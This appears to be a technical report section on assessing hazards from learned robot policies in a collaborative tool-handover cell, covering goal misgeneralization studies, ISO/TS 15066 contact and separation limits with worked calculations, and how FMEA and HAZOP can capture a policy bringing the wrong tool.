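Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics policies on demonstrations that a fleet of two-armed robots collected over 12 months. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests of these policies on physical robots and in a simulator based on Veo, Google's video-generating model. Asking for an unfamiliar object reduced success more than a new background or a distracting toy did. In a significant portion of the simulated failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy chose the wrong object. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which had been in its training data. This fault may differ from the one in the example cell, since a policy that has never seen such a brush may not recognise it. Either fault would put a worker in much the same danger if the robot picked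 up a familiar knife instead of the new tool the worker had asked for.

A different approach is to have a general-purpose model control the arm. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 with access to the cameras and no demonstrations of the tasks. The models wrote code to move the arm. On the LIBERO-PRO tests, which change object positions and instructions, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 34.9% for π0.5.

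The gap was just as clear on real arms, where Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, against 30 for π0.5 and 49 for FLUX 3 Action, another specialist robot policy. When told to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, both specialist policies sometimes picked up the hammer, while Opus 5.5 got all nine attempts right. Its four failures in the 108 trials were failures of capability. It spilled twice while pouring, and two bowls rolled off the table.

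These models show little sign of the slot-1 fault because they have no demonstrations in which the driver is always in slot 1. They can still do the wrong task when an instruction is ambiguous. In almost all the failed attempts in LIBERO's Goal group, the model stopped as though it had finished. The instructions did not specify, for example, which side of the stove counts as the front, and human reviewers found the model's interpretation reasonable.

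The fault could also return through memory. In a further experiment, Bagherieh and colleagues let the model keep notes and code from practice, which raised its success on a set of two-armed tasks from 26.4% to 84.1%. Each practice attempt used a new layout, but a model that practised on an unchanging rack might well write down that the driver is in slot 1.

These systems are not ready for the example cell. Successful trials took 280 seconds on average, of which the model spent 211 reasoning. The model cannot reconsider a movement once the arm has started, which is a serious drawback near a person who may move. The team also let the model clear the error and carry on after a collision had stopped the arm. Without this, it succeeded in 94 trials instead of 104. Letting the model carry on is much less acceptable when the arm has hit a worker than when it has hit a bin.

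### New coworkers

There is less evidence about new people than about new layouts, and much of it comes from simulated partners. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated humanoid robot that takes a parcel from a partner's hand. The robot and its partner learned together by trial and error, with largely the same reward. In two training runs, the robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with its own partner, but only 31% with scripted partners it had not trained with.

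The main reason was timing. Waiting reduced the reward, so the partner always offered the parcel at once, and the robot learned to meet it at a fixed moment. When the researchers delayed the robot's own partner by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. The robot arrived too early, with its hand already closing. This is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, since the robot usually failed to get a proper grip on the parcel. But like the slot-1 fault, it came from a regularity that held throughout training.

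In half the training episodes, the partner could be a saved earlier version as well as the current one. This did not help, because all the versions had the same timing. Similarly, an integrator could record ten demonstrators for the example cell and gain very little if all ten stand on the east side and reach with their right hand.

The researchers then gave the robot extra training in which the partner waited for a random time of up to one second before each offer. The robot was not told how long the wait would be. Success with unfamiliar partners rose to about 80% in both runs, compared with 35% and 41% after the same amount of extra training without the delays. With one kind of partner, success stayed below 5% for every version of the robot. This partner withdrew the parcel for good if the robot moved it more than 3 cm before the partner let go.

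*Moving Out* (2025) also used simulated partners in place of people for shared physical tasks. On one map, an existing method called CoMeDi completed 63% of the task with familiar partners and 38% with unfamiliar ones. The study's own method fell only from 79% to 71% on that map, but from 60% to 39% on another. The effect of a new partner evidently depends on the task as well as the training.

Results with real people are less alarming. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of two assembly tasks, one of which involved handing over tools and bolts. The model completed every step in every attempt with a collaborator who had not appeared in training. A second model, which lacked π0.5's earlier training on general robot tasks, succeeded at assembling a small chair only when the person attached the parts in one of two orders, although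 the demonstrations contained both equally often.

Even π0.5 sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. It plans several movements at a time, and some of the demonstrated sequences began while the robot was waiting and ended during the handover, so the policy could learn to start the handover too soon. In a small test in which a person sat still for five minutes, one version made about seven premature handovers. Xu and colleagues eliminated these by steering the policy back towards its waiting positions.

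*HABIT* (2026) found only modest losses when the people around the robot differed from those in training. The study suggests that rotating operators and clothing colours during data collection helped. Both collisions it describes happened when two people moved at the same time, whereas the training data always had one person and one robot.

This literature has less evidence on people like the seated, left-handed worker in the example cell. *MobileH2R* (2025) comes closest on posture. Five people each handed six objects to a mobile robot under two conditions. The robot took 24 of 30 when they stood and offered the objects normally, and 19 of 30 when they might sit, walk downstairs or deliberately make things difficult. With so few attempts and several things changed at once, these results can't isolate the effect of sitting.

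Research on handovers often excludes left-handedness to keep the data consistent. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) used a dataset of 8,672 handovers between 13 pairs of people, and left out the one pair with a left-handed member. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) let six users hand over objects however they liked, but only with the right hand. This is sensible when comparing methods, but it gives an assessor no evidence about left-handed handovers. Tests that isolate a partner's height are just as hard to find. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) presents a promising design that adapts the time and place of the handover to the user's upper-body movements, which at least gives the policy the information it would need to adjust to such differences.

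The worker and the layout may also change at the same time, as in the example cell. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, note that research on unfamiliar partners has mostly kept the environment familiar. Adding up the separate effects of the two changes could be misleading, because a policy that copes with either one alone might still fail when both happen.

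### From failed tasks to injuries

Most of these experiments were simulated, and the physical ones were short laboratory tasks with objects such as cans, cubes and bowls. Picking the wrong can and dropping the right one each count as one failure. None of the studies measured injuries or estimated how often a policy would hand someone a blade.

Some studies recorded contact between robot and person. Xu and colleagues counted bumps to the hands of 16 participants during a longer assembly task. The faster of two versions of the policy averaged 0.5 bumps per person and the more cautious one 0.06, but they did not report how hard the bumps were. Khoshnazar and colleagues counted contacts above 20 newtons with the partner's simulated hand. Adding random delays in training, which also prepared the robot better for new partners, cut these contacts from 10.7% to 1.9% of attempts in one run and from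 7.9% to 2.5% in the other.

How safe people feel is a poor substitute for such measurements, but it can conflict with their other ratings of a method. In the test where six users handed over objects with their right hands, they rated the new method as better at adapting to how they held an object but felt less safe with it than with the older one.

An assessor also can't use these failure rates directly in a risk assessment. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the familiar action wrong in most of their 381 probes, so 69% is a poor estimate of the failure rate on an ordinary working day. An assessor would need to know how often people rearrange the tools, which the workshop can answer, and how often the policy then brings the wrong one, which requires a test on that rack. The UR5e policy failed 16 of 20 times after two cans changed places, which suggests that the second rate could be high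 for a policy that learned from a single layout. Some of those failures, though, may have been only missed grasps.

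## Contact limits and separation distances

Nobody can yet estimate how often the arm in the example cell will bring the wrong tool, but an engineer can try to make sure that the arm cannot hurt anyone, whatever it brings. Under ISO/TS 15066, the two main ways to do this are to limit how hard a moving arm hits a person and to stop the arm before it reaches them. Both work without any knowledge of the arm's task, so the same limits apply whether the policy's goal is right or wrong. Someone still has to choose those limits, and the right values depend on which part of the body the arm might hit and what it is holding.

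### The collaborative techniques

ISO/TS 15066 named the three techniques on ANSI's list: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. It also included a fourth, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) point out in *New standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer counts the monitored stop as a collaborative technique, although monitored standstill remains a safety function.

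The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed the techniques without explaining how to implement them. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the new edition makes the formula for separation distance binding. The contact limits and the method for measuring impacts are in annexes that only give guidance, but the main text refers to the limits and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. The limits did not change, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) confirm in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, so studies of ISO/TS 15066 still apply.

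### From pain to a speed limit

The contact limits come mostly from measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a blunt metal probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 used these results to set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. These limits apply to slow, sustained contact. For most regions they double when contact lasts less than half a second, because people tolerate more in a brief knock.

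A robot controller needs a speed limit because it can control the robot's speed before a collision but not the force during one. Zanella and colleagues show how to convert a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot as a mass mR moving at speed v, the body part as a mass mH at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which is mR·v / (mR + mH) by conservation of momentum. The spring is then most compressed and the force is highest, so a later rebound doesn't change the peak force.

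By that moment, the collision has put an energy of ½μv² into the spring, where

μ = 1 / (1/mH + 1/mR)

is called the reduced mass. A spring pushing back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's mass as mR = M/2 + mL, where M is the mass of its moving parts and mL is the load, including the gripper.

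Suppose the arm in the example cell has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, so mR is 11 kg. For a hand, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a sustained force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kg. Doubling the force limit for a brief impact gives 280 N. The reduced mass is 1 / (1/0.6 + 1/11), or about 0.57 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s, which is roughly walking pace.

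The robot's mass hardly affects this result. Raising mR from 11 to 100 kg would lower the permitted speed only from 1.36 to 1.32 m/s, because a hand is light and the impact pushes it away. The calculation therefore relies heavily on the hand being free to move.

### Clamped hands, faces and heads

ISO/TS 15066 calls contact transient if the body part can recoil, and quasi-static if the robot can clamp it against something. The force limit is lower for quasi-static contact, but Zanella and colleagues argue that lowering the limit isn't enough. A hand trapped against the tool rack acts as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ equals mR and the spring absorbs all of the robot's energy. The ISO/TS 15066 formula doesn't account for this, and they conclude that it may underestimate the risk.

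The contact limits for the face and skull are not doubled for brief impacts. The table applies the values in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi to the 11 kg example arm. The clamped speeds use the stricter calculation that Zanella and colleagues recommend.

| Body region | Sustained limit (N) | Brief limit (N) | Permitted speed if clamped (m/s) | Permitted speed if free to recoil (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
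| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 0.15 | 1.36 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 0.24 | 1.23 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The arm is allowed to hit a free hand at about ten times the speed allowed for a face. The new edition of Part 2 also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face or head, which ISO/TS 15066 emphasised less.

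If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, Zanella and colleagues recommend assuming the face. For a Franka Emika Panda arm with no tool, this limits the speed to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. They calculate that an arm could safely move more than ten times as fast if contact were known to be limited to, say, a forearm that was free to recoil. An integrator under pressure to deliver a productive cell therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the arm will never reach anyone's face.

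Researchers disagree about whether contact limits should be based on pain. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) object that a risk assessment needs to measure how severe an injury would be, which pain thresholds do not do. Zanella and colleagues reply that pain starts at lower loads than even mild injury, so a limit based on pain is conservative. That seems right for blunt contact, which the Mainz study tested.

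### One collision, five readings

Kirschner and colleagues also found that careful readers of ISO/TS 15066 can reach very different speed limits for the same collision. The document's early definitions of transient and quasi-static contact depend only on whether the body part can recoil, while its later definitions also depend on how long the contact lasts. Many cobots now back away as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot briefly presses a hand against a table, the contact is not transient, because the hand cannot recoil, but it is too short to be quasi-static under the later definition.

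They worked out five ways to assess this collision:

- Treat it as transient, and use the ordinary mass of a hand in the formula.
- Treat it as transient, but give the hand infinite mass because it cannot move.
- Do the same, but calculate the robot's mass from its posture instead of using M/2 + mL.
- Treat it as quasi-static, and measure the force against the lower limit.
- Treat it as quasi-static, but measure the force against the higher limit for brief contact.

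For a UR10e arm from Universal Robots, the first reading allowed about 1.25 m/s and the second only 0.28 m/s. (They set their test speeds slightly below the formula's results.)

The team then tested four commercial robots by driving them into a device that imitates a trapped hand. They did not try the speeds from the first reading because they expected forces above 500 N, the most the device could take. Even at the much slower speeds from the second reading, all four robots exceeded the 280 N limit when the device was near the middle of their working area, with forces from 289 to 427 N. When the device was 10 to 20 cm farther out, only one exceeded the limit. The third reading needs a full model of the robot, which the team had only for the Franka arm. It allowed that arm to move faster than the second reading did, and the measured forces were 347 and 413 N. For a person's back, however,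 the formula mostly predicted more force than the team measured.

They conclude that nobody should rely on the formula for trapped hands, and that integrators should measure instead. Finding a safe speed for one position and one body part took about 0.87 hours, so three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. The integrator has to repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes.

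The 2025 edition probably does not settle the matter. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* describes the edition's two kinds of contact by whether the body part can recoil, so contact with the trapped hand would be quasi-static however quickly the robot backs away. But the limits and the underlying model have not changed.

Learned policies also make it harder to choose where to measure contact force. For one robot, a KUKA LWR iiwa, moving the collision by 10 cm raised the force from 279 to 368 N. Integrators choose measurement points by looking at the path the arm will follow and drawing on experience. A learned policy can take a different path for each handover, and retraining can change its paths even when the hardware stays the same. An integrator would have to measure everywhere the arm can reach, or set a speed low enough for the worst point.

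### Robots too weak to need the usual safeguards

The 2025 edition of Part 1 introduced two classes of robot. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less and a maximum force of 50 N or less. Its physical limitations must keep it within these limits without relying on safety functions. Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 N is below the pain threshold for every part of the body in the Mainz study. All other industrial robots, including the arm in the example cell, are Class II.

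The class determines how reliable the safety functions must be. Engineers rate this reliability by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). A Class I robot needs only PL b, which a single circuit with no self-checking can achieve. A Class II robot needs PL d. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. This figure covers only failures of the safety function, such as the circuit that enforces the speed limit, and excludes errors by the learned policy, such as bringing the wrong tool.

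The classification also excludes whatever the arm is holding, because Part 1 covers the robot without its gripper or tool. A Class I arm would still be Class I with the deburring knife in its gripper. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Nelson Shea asked a robot safety conference in 2016 whether a weak or force-limited robot handling a knife would be acceptable as a collaborative application. Under Part 2, the integrator has to answer that question. Ferraro and colleagues warn that high-risk applications will need safety functions better than PL b.

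### Stopping before contact

The simplest industrial form of speed and separation monitoring is a light curtain around the robot that stops it when someone crosses the beam (*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024)). More elaborate systems divide the floor into zones. The robot runs at full speed while a person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the inner one (*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021)).

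The size of the zones depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot system. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula as

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

with these terms:

- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. If nobody measures the person's speed, the engineer assumes 1.6 m/s.
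- Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot moving at 5 m/s that reacts in 4 milliseconds, then takes 100 milliseconds and 50 mm to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.166 m, the robot covers 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 m before braking and 0.050 m while braking, and the robot's position is uncertain by 0.05 mm. The total is 0.236 m before adding C and Zd, which depend on the sensor. If the sensor and controller took 100 milliseconds to react instead of 4, the total would be 0.87 m.

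An engineer can also turn the formula around to find how fast the robot may move at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this for a robot that brakes at a constant rate a after a reaction time T. With S for the current distance, u for the person's speed and the position errors included in C, the permitted speed towards the person is

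v = √(u² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − u

If the example arm brakes at 5 m/s², reacts in 0.1 seconds and has a C of 0.1 m, it may approach the worker at about 1.3 m/s from a metre away and 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. It has to stop when the distance falls to 0.26 m.

Under this technique, the arm can never put a tool into a moving hand. It has to stop short and wait for the worker to reach out and take the tool. This makes a blunt collision very unlikely but does little to prevent a cut from the knife, because the separation distance applies only to moving parts. The worker may reach right up to a stationary blade while the system works as intended.

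### Why the policy's goal makes no difference to the limits

A device can enforce a speed limit without recognising tools. If the device is separate from the policy, nothing the policy has learned can raise the limit. Under the same limit, the slot-1 policy from the example cell and a policy that had learned the task correctly would hit a hand equally hard.

Limits can also hold during training. Zanella and colleagues describe a study in which a policy learned its task by trial and error while the controller had a fixed budget of energy to pass to the robot. They note that the same method could keep a robot below a safe energy level during training and afterwards.

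Power and force limiting is designed on the assumption that the arm will eventually hit someone, and it keeps the blow tolerable. For blunt contact, an assessor who sets the speed for the worst case does not need to know how often the policy goes wrong. This is an advantage over methods that depend on predicting what the policy will do.

### What the numbers leave to the analyst

The integrator still has to enter the values that determine the limits, including the body region, the contact area and the load. These values follow from the program for a programmed arm, but for a learned policy they depend partly on the policy's objective.

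Suppose that, because the arm offers tools to hands, the integrator of the example cell expected contact only with hands and set the speed limit at 1.36 m/s. The policy may instead have learned to offer the tool at a fixed point east of the bench, which is at face height for the seated worker. According to the two-mass model, an 11 kg arm hitting a face at that speed produces about 660 N, ten times the force limit of 65 N. This hazard would arise even if the device enforcing the speed limit worked, because the policy's proxy goal moved the contact to a part of the body that the integrator had ruled out.

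The same thing can happen with clamping. An integrator might allow the higher speed over the open bench and a lower one near the rack, where a hand could get caught. If the policy takes an unexpected path and the robot presses someone's hand against the edge of the bench, it does so at a speed chosen for areas where a hand can move away.

The knife is a worse problem, because no reasonable speed makes it safe. The pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The permitted force is the maximum pressure multiplied by the contact area, so the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 100 N/cm² is below the pain threshold everywhere in the Mainz study. At that pressure, if the rounded end of the torque driver touches the hand over 1 cm², it may push with 100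 N, and the example arm may move at about 0.5 m/s. A knife edge 0.1 mm wide, touching along 1 cm, has a hundredth of that area, so the permitted force is 1 N and the permitted speed is about 5 mm/s.

Even this figure overstates what the model can show. The Mainz probe was flat, with rounded edges and an area of 1.4 cm², so it provides no evidence about cuts. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and that its users are to avoid sharp contact in all cases. An integrator who had listed "hand over the knife" as a task would know that it needed other protection, such as a sheath or a tray from which the worker picks up the knife. But if the integrator attached this protection to slot 3, where the knife was before the swap, the arm would fetch the knife from slot 1 and present it without the protection, at the speed approved for the driver.

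Limiting a robot's speed does not prevent burns from hot parts, and ISO deals with temperature in a separate clause. A policy that has learned to pick up parts from the tray where they have always cooled may hand over a hot one after somebody rearranges the trays.

A dropped load can also do harm while the arm stays within its speed limit. If the policy releases a tool at the usual handover point when nobody is there to take it, the tool reaches about 4.4 m/s after falling one metre, however slowly the arm was moving. IBF Solutions notes that the new standards require that a normal stop not release the load unintentionally. This requirement helps when the robot stops, but it does not cover a policy that commands the gripper to open at the wrong time.

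Part 2 has clauses on setting the payload and the tool centre point, a reference point on the tool that the controller uses in its calculations. Both of these routine settings also depend on the tool, so whoever enters them must know what the arm will hold. If the arm picks up a longer tool than expected and turns its wrist, the tip of the tool moves faster than the reference point. Where the policy chooses the tool, the settings should cover the longest and heaviest object on the rack.

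### The four questions

Contact limits can describe part of the hazard. An analyst can specify the force, speed and contact area when the arm touches a hand, and Part 2's list of significant hazards now includes a table for grippers and tools. These terms describe the injury well, but they don't show whether the robot brought the tool the worker requested, so a correct knife delivery and a wrong one get the same description.

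Part 2 gives the analyst some help finding the hazard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* counts 22 tasks that the integrator must consider, up from 10, and they now include changes to the application and software integration. A careful analyst might count a rearranged rack as a change to the application. The contact assessment also covers body regions and clamping, which could lead the analyst to notice the seated worker's face. But neither the tasks nor the contact assessment includes a check for features that stayed the same in all 400 demonstrations. ISO says that robot applications vary too much for anyone to list every significant hazard.

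For blunt contact, the method mostly avoids the need to estimate likelihood. Contact limits cannot make an injury from a blade tolerable, so it matters how often the arm will present one, and the method does not help estimate that.

The method's strongest point is that an inspector can verify compliance by measuring the arm's speed, stopping distance and impact force, without knowing anything about the network. The results depend on which positions and tools the inspector chooses, so testing the example cell with the driver in the gripper does not cover the knife. Taking the knife off the rack would remove that gap, but an integrator could meet every contact and distance limit for the driver without ever considering that change.

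## Failure mode and effects analysis

Contact limits apply whatever the arm is doing, so an engineer can set them without listing the ways the policy might go wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with such a list. A team divides a machine or process into parts, writes down how each part could fail, and scores each failure to decide which to address first. One score is for likelihood, so the team has to estimate how often the arm will bring the wrong tool.

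### Filling in the form

The team first lists each item, such as the gripper, the camera or the policy, and its function. A failure mode is a way an item can fail to perform its function. For each failure mode, the team records the effects, the causes and the existing controls, which are measures that prevent or reveal the failure.

The car industry's main FMEA guide is a 2019 handbook from its American and German associations, AIAG and VDA. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, describes the handbook's process version as a seven-step procedure. The handbook links each failure mode to an effect one level up in the system and a cause one level down. For example, if a gripper's failure mode is a weak grip, the effect appears in the handover and the cause lies in the rubber pads.

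The team then rates severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A detection rating of 10 means the existing controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Many of the scales were written with customers in mind. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, severity ranks 1 to 8 run from a fault the customer probably won't notice to a product that doesn't work. Only ranks 9 and 10 cover anything worse, such as an injury.

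### From a product to a priority table

Traditionally, the team multiplied the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. But the ratings are ranks, and multiplying them can produce odd scores. Quality Digest compares a failure rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance that inspectors rarely catch. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) gives a more extreme pair, in which a catastrophic failure and a trivial one both score 10.

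Older practice partly corrected for this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority, which the team looks up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the team must find a suitable action or improve the controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium. The engineering body SAE International (2021) added the method to its FMEA standard.

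### Two entries for the example cell

The table shows how an integrator might fill in the form for two failures. The ratings are invented.

| | Worn gripper | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Gripper | Learned policy |
| Function | Hold the tool until the worker takes it | Deliver the tool that the worker asked for |
| Failure mode | The grip weakens and the tool slips | The policy smoothly delivers a different tool |
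| Effect | The driver falls on the worker's foot | The worker grasps a knife blade |
| Cause | Worn rubber pads | The driver was in slot 1 in every demonstration |
| Existing control | Weekly test of grip force | Test deliveries on the original rack |
| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 | Unknown |
| Detection | 2 | Unknown |
| RPN | 54 | 9 to 900 |

A failure mode and effects analysis worksheet can clearly record that the robot used the wrong tool, but a technician who took the robot cell apart after the accident would find no faulty part to replace.

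Occurrence is hard to rate for failures of the policy. Grippers of the same model wear in much the same way, so the integrator can rate their failures from the maker's data and service records. The policy has no comparable history. A similar cell elsewhere has a different rack and a policy trained on different demonstrations, and retraining makes this cell's own record out of date.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates occurrence on a numerical scale, from "failure unlikely" at less than 0.01% to "failures inevitable" at more than 5%. The slot-1 policy belongs at the bottom of this scale on the original rack and at the top on the swapped rack. If the tools are swapped for 2% of the requests for the driver, the overall failure rate is 2%, somewhere in the middle of the scale. But that rate depends on how often people in the workshop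 swap the tools, so it would change if a less tidy shift took over, even if the policy stayed the same.

Some guidance would produce a misleadingly low occurrence rating here. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests basing occurrence on validation data, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. An integrator who validated the policy only on the original rack would find no wrong deliveries and enter an occurrence rating of 1. Ranjith's other recommendation, to consider real-world performance and how often each scenario arises, is better advice for this cell. Under the more cautious approach in the 2022 medical study, a team without details of a model's robustness has to assume that the model is unreliable. This is safe, but unless someone tests the policies, one trained on a single layout gets the same rating as one trained on four.

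Detection is difficult because a robot that delivers the knife smoothly operates within normal speeds, forces and positions and triggers no error code, whereas a force sensor can pick up a slipping tool. Ranjith notes that AI failures are often silent and typically gives them detection ratings between 6 and 10. The worker might notice the blade in time, but relying on that makes the person at risk the control. SAE's standard includes a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, which suits a running robot better than ratings based on inspection before the product ships. In the example cell, though, the monitor would have to recognise tools.

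With severity rated 9 and detection rated 6, the wrong-tool failure scores 54 if occurrence is 1, the same as the worn gripper, and 540 if occurrence is 10. The action-priority table doesn't solve this, because at that severity the result depends most on occurrence, the rating with the least evidence behind it.

### Whether FMEA can represent the hazard

Critics often describe FMEA as a method for broken parts. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, for example, group it with techniques that focus on component failures and are less suited to unsafe interactions between people and machines. Applied to the example cell, the argument would run as follows:

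1. FMEA records the ways in which items can fail.
2. An item fails when it loses the ability to perform its required function.
3. During the wrong delivery, every item in the cell can do everything that it could do on the day of approval.
4. Therefore, FMEA cannot record the wrong delivery.

The third premise is true, since nothing has worn out and the policy was never able to find the driver on a swapped rack. The second premise is weak because it uses a hardware definition of failure. In a functional FMEA, the team starts from what the system is supposed to do and counts any way of not doing it as a failure. The function "deliver the tool that the worker asked for" can therefore fail while every part works.

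The AIAG and VDA handbook already takes this approach. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) list its seven types of failure in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*. A function can be absent, partial, intermittent or delayed, degrade over time, exceed its limit, or operate when nobody intended it to. They point out that a team can use the list before choosing the parts.

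They tried it on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs with a neural network. The network's output includes a category (the speed limit) and a continuous quantity (the distance to the sign), and either can be wrong while the other is right. They class an incorrect speed limit as a partial function, so delivering the wrong tool would presumably count as one too. An analyst working through the list could easily miss this, because a robot that hands over a knife by mistake has still made a complete delivery on time. Their addition to the list, "early function", is more helpful for handovers because it would prompt a team to consider the premature offers that Xu and colleagues saw from π0.5.

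The functional reply also depends on how the integrator words the function. If the wording is "fetch the driver from slot 1", the policy still performs its function after the swap. Campean and colleagues follow the handbook and treat an incorrect input as a failure of the preceding function. An analyst could therefore enter the swap as a failure by whoever stocks the rack, add slot labels as a control, and never examine the policy's response. So FMEA can record the policy's failure, contrary to the argument, but a team probably won't record it.

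### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the team more help in finding failures. It is structured brainstorming that dates from the 1960s and is established in the chemical industry. The team describes what each part of the system should do, then combines that description with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, recommends using HAZOP alongside FMEA for AI-driven robots.

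The most useful guide word for the example cell is "other than", which means that something else happens instead of what the designer intended. Applied to "the arm brings the requested tool", it gives the deviation "the arm brings a different tool". "Reverse" might suggest a tool offered blade first.

However, finding the deviation does not explain it. A team could reasonably conclude that the arm might bring something other than the driver because the camera misread the tool. The team would then order better lighting, which would not help.

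A team could get further by applying the same guide word to the conditions of the demonstrations. In the example cell, the changes that cause trouble are "the driver is in a slot other than slot 1" and "the worker reaches with a hand other than the right". But someone must already have recorded that the driver was always in slot 1, and people tend not to record things that never vary. Guide words make the team's reasoning more systematic, but the team still has to supply the ideas. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) observe in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* that hazard analysis still relies mainly on human reasoning, past experience, checklists and spreadsheets.

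### A robot that assists in mammography

Stefanakos and colleagues applied guide words to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype designed to support patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff cannot support them because of the radiation. Contact limits alone don't suit such a robot, since it has to stay in contact with the patient to do its job.

The team first drew a diagram of the whole procedure with the help of radiographers, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They then analysed it with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems that uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. At each step and decision, the team considered which guide words applied, what could cause the deviation, what it would do to the patient and how the system might detect it. They rated each hazard as high, medium, low or merely an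 annoyance, and did not estimate numerical probabilities.

Many of the hazards involved no broken component. For instance, an arm could start moving before the patient was ready, or the radiographer could misread the state of the system. The team also used STPA to examine mistakes by the people involved. They found 35 unsafe control actions, which are commands or omissions that lead to a hazard in a particular context, and seven common types of user error.

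The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One of the new requirements keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Another makes the robot wait for a minimum time after any change of posture. These are specific enough for an engineer to test, though the team has yet to check them on a deployed system. The analysis relied on a model of the procedure and expert judgement.

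The study is good evidence that analysts can use guide words to find hazards in a robot whose parts all work, but weaker evidence that they can find a wrong goal this way. MammoBot's arms follow a planned path that the radiographer approves before they move, so the team had less reason to look for a wrong goal. When they considered the system detecting the wrong posture, they listed misclassification, blocked views and poor lighting as causes. A similar analysis of the example cell might well attribute errors to the camera without considering whether the policy has the wrong goal.

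### Versions of FMEA for AI

Recent versions of FMEA include lists of failures typical of machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the process of making a model. It divides this process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and gives likely failures and remedies for each.

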